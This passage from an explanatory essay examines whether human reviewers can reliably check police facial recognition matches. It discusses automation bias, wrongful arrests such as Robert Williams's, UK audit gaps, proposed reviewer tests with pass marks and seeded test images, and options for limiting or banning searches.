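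However, the country needs few reviewers, and forces can find them by testing the staff they already have. Keeping them could be harder if the job is repetitive and offers no promotion. A force would need to track who leaves and how they scored on the test, which a shared bureau could manage more easily than a small force or a supermarket.

### Will reviewers stay independent?

Training does not solve automation bias. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. In other studies, explaining an algorithm's answer made people trust the answer more, even when it was wrong. A supplier that highlights the matching features of two faces might therefore make its product harder to review.

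An employer can hide the score and the case notes from reviewers and make their rejections final, instead of asking them to resist the bias. Green himself considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary answer before showing them the algorithm's. These changes don't require a large budget, but senior officers have to enforce them.

New York had a specialist unit and a rule that a match was only a lead, but officers still arrested Trevis Williams. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the victim had picked him out of a photo line-up, although he was 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

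### Will anyone notice and correct failures?

This premise currently has the weakest support. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales could show that they had completed the required audit of their searches. Even when a failure becomes public, an organisation may blame the person closest to it without fixing the cause.

Green cites Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. The technology companies involved and the police chief, James Craig, all blamed the police investigation. Craig called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Officers had indeed not checked Williams's alibi, but Craig had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Disciplining two officers did not make it more accurate, and those who chose to use it had good reason to expect a wrongful arrest.

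Detroit adopted much stricter rules in 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit, four years after his arrest. Rite Aid likewise accepted new controls only after the FTC took it to court. A police force that tested its reviewers regularly could discover a problem before someone had to sue.

### Green's alternative to relying on reviewers

Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, a criticism that would remain even if reviewers became very good. Officials can praise the algorithm's precision and answer objections by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. For example, Austria's employment service justified an algorithm for assessing job seekers by its objectivity, but also described it as a mere "second opinion".

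The UK's response to bias in the Police National Database's algorithm partly fits this description. Police kept using the algorithm and pointed to the people checking its results, but the government also commissioned an inspection and chose a replacement algorithm.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before adopting it, in two stages:

1. The agency publishes a report explaining why the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm is reliable enough. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It must also plan how to monitor them afterwards.
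2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the system. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green would leave decisions that need little discretion mainly to the algorithm, if it is trustworthy, and decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people. Comparing two faces seems to belong to the first group, and deciding whether to arrest someone to the second. If so, a police force might do better to pay for more corroboration than for further review of the photographs. Green does not draw this conclusion for the police, and thinks only a ban could remedy the harms in Detroit.

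The proposal to test reviewers before adopting a system has limits. A laboratory test can't fully reproduce the pressure on an officer in the street, and elected councillors may approve a system without understanding the results. It is also too late to do this for face searches of the national database, which British police have run since 2013. But before any force uses the planned national system, the Home Office could have police operators review lists from the new algorithm, publish their error rates and set a maximum rate.

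### The case for reviewed searches

Police have made many arrests using facial recognition. New York's force made 2,878 in its first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New Statesman (2026) reported that live facial recognition helped police in London arrest more than 1,300 suspects between January 2024 and September 2025. Police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. HMICFRS considers retrospective search a "valuable and proportionate" tool when police use it appropriately. Retrospective search has reduced the need to circulate people's images in media appeals, which can expose them to public suspicion.

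Supporters can also argue that people misidentify suspects without software. A police force that gave up facial recognition would still rely on witnesses and officers to identify suspects, and current systems are more accurate than the typical person. It would be unreasonable to expect a reviewed search to be perfect without expecting the same of the methods that would replace it.

But the two methods can lead police to different people. An officer who thinks she recognises a local man is choosing from people she has met, while a national search covers about 19 million photographs and can return a lookalike who lives 100 miles away, as it did with Choudhury. Without a search, police may have no suspect at all, which is bad for the victim but doesn't lead them to detain a lookalike.

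Arrest totals can't settle the question, because they include any wrongful arrests and don't show how many suspects police would have found anyway. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from retrospective search, although an earlier inspection report had urged them to use it more. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes how Cheshire Constabulary uses the technology against crimes such as theft, and labels the practice "Untested".

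### A minimum that an inspector could test

An inspector cannot measure whether a force has "adequate resources", but could check six specific requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer passes a face comparison test | Accuracy varies widely between people, and years of service do not predict it | Home Office guidance requires officers with direct access to the immigration database to demonstrate their skill |
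| Each review has protected time | In experiments, time pressure reduced accuracy and increased reliance on the algorithm | The AI Act requires "necessary support" but no minimum time |
| A second reviewer decides blind before a stop, arrest or removal from a shop | Labels showing an earlier answer shifted people's judgements in experiments | The AI Act requires two separate checks in some cases, but may not require the second to be blind |
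| A named auditor can open the images and records | Seven British forces had no auditor, and two had auditors without database access | British forces must audit 1% of searches |
| Reviewers receive test images with known answers during normal work | Laboratory studies support the idea, but do not test it in police work | None of the laws or standards discussed here requires it |
| Searches stop when no trained reviewer is available | No direct test | The AI Act requires that overseers be able to decide not to use a system |

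The main technical standards do not fill these gaps. ISO/IEC 19795, the international series on testing biometric systems, concentrates on the accuracy of algorithms. One part considers the staff who attend a system, but Edakoth and colleagues point out that the series does not address human review of matches. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) defines the role of a "facial reviewer" who examines candidate lists, but its guidance treats review as independent of the algorithm and concentrates on procedures. A force could follow every step and still not know how many false matches get past both the software and the reviewer.

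### Setting the pass mark

The test should use false matches from the kind of software the reviewer will check. On the hardest such pairs in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers had a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.24. On versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, people's sensitivity was between 1.64 and 1.75. Someone equally ready to answer "same" or "different" would get about 73% of pairs right at the lower sensitivity and about 80% at the higher. An employer that used the easier test would overestimate how well its reviewers could catch the software's mistakes.

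A short test can separate good reviewers from average ones. If a reviewer accepts a share $a$ of false matches, the test contains $n$ of them and the pass mark allows $k$ mistakes, the chance of passing is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}a^i(1-a)^{n-i}$$

assuming the pairs are equally hard. Suppose the test has 40 false matches and allows four mistakes. A reviewer who accepts 21% of false matches, like the average volunteer, would pass about 6% of the time, and one who accepts 5% would pass 95% of the time. The test also needs true matches, or someone could pass by answering "different" every time. With 20 true matches, it would take about 50 minutes at the volunteers' pace.

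The force would have to decide how many mistakes to allow. A stricter pass mark excludes more poor reviewers but leaves fewer people to do the work, so the force should publish the pass mark and the share of staff who pass.

### Testing reviewers during normal work

Reviewers may concentrate harder on an annual test than on routine work. Seeding avoids this by mixing test images with known answers, like the decoys described earlier, into the normal workload. For a retrospective search, the force could use a photograph of a volunteer who is not in the reference database, so that every candidate the software returned would be wrong. In other tests, it could temporarily add an older photograph of the volunteer to the database and see whether the reviewer found it.

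The system would have to withdraw the result before it reached an investigator, because the wrong candidates would be real people. It would also have to log the search as a test.

A single mistake is weak evidence that a reviewer is worse than others. Over ten false matches, a reviewer who accepts 21% of them has a 91% chance of making at least one mistake, but a reviewer who accepts 5% still has a 40% chance. A supervisor should therefore look at the running total. At one test a week each, a single reviewer would take about nine months to see 40 false matches, while a team of ten would see that many in a month. The supervisor would therefore discover a problem affecting the whole team, such as a misleading screen, much sooner than a problem with one person.

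Adding one test for every 50 real searches would mean 6,000 extra reviews a year across the UK. At ten minutes each and £40 an hour, they would cost about £40,000. The ICO says all forces should routinely test for bias from the technology, its training data and the choice of people on watchlists. Test images of people from different groups would show whether reviewers reduce that bias or add to it.

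### Stopping when nobody is available

If a force runs searches without trained reviewers, the people it wrongly matches bear most of the burden. A rule that searches must stop when no trained reviewer is available would shift some of that burden to the force. Detectives would complain about the delay, and senior officers would have a reason to pay for more reviewers. The rule would also make it harder to blame an untrained constable for a decision that the force should not have given them.

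In an emergency, such as a search for a missing child at 2am, a force might have no trained reviewer on duty. A shared bureau could keep one on call. If that failed, a senior officer could authorise the search on condition that nobody was arrested or forcibly stopped because of the result until a trained reviewer had checked it. An inspector could then look at how often the force used this exception.

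The rule is harder to apply to live facial recognition, where a reviewer may be on duty but have only seconds to look. The practical equivalent there is to let the person walk away if the reviewer has not decided, although some wanted people would escape as a result.

### Using the technology less

A force can also reduce the amount of review it needs by running fewer searches. If only a third of the UK's 300,000 searches concerned serious crimes and police ran only those, staff who could have spent ten minutes on each search could spend thirty. If the error rate stayed the same, there would be two-thirds fewer wrong matches.

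According to the Federation of American Scientists, Maryland limits police facial recognition to specific, serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. Big Brother Watch says there may be a place for retrospective search if the law limits it in the same way as DNA and fingerprinting. Gikay (2026), responding to the Home Office's consultation, proposes that some deployments should need independent authorisation as well as the force's own. The independent authoriser could ask for proof that the reviewers had passed their test.

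Limiting searches to violent crime might have prevented the arrests of Choudhury, for burglary, and Trevis Williams, for public lewdness, but it would not have protected Christopher Gatlin. Police arrested him for a brutal assault on a security guard after searching with a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Officers steered the guard towards identifying Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. Serious charges can lead to long detention, so a force with this limit would still need careful reviewers. Victims of the excluded crimes would also lose a possible lead.

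Raising the threshold is cheaper, but the remaining false matches are harder for reviewers to recognise, and the system misses more true matches. How many more depends on the images. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons, the best system in NIST's tests misses about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots. The same system missed about one in 30 in a harder test with photographs from kiosks, and CCTV images are often worse than those.

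Users can also ignore or work around a strict setting. When the ACLU tested Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. A detective who got no results from a poor surveillance image searched instead with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

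San Francisco and Boston have banned all police use of facial recognition. A ban prevents wrongful arrests that start with a police search using the software, and it is the only one of these options that satisfies people who object to the surveillance itself. Police also lose the correct identifications the software would have produced, though they might make some of them without it.

A force with few tested reviewers could immediately limit searches to the most serious cases, then allow more as other staff pass the test. This would be an alternative to both a ban and unrestricted use.
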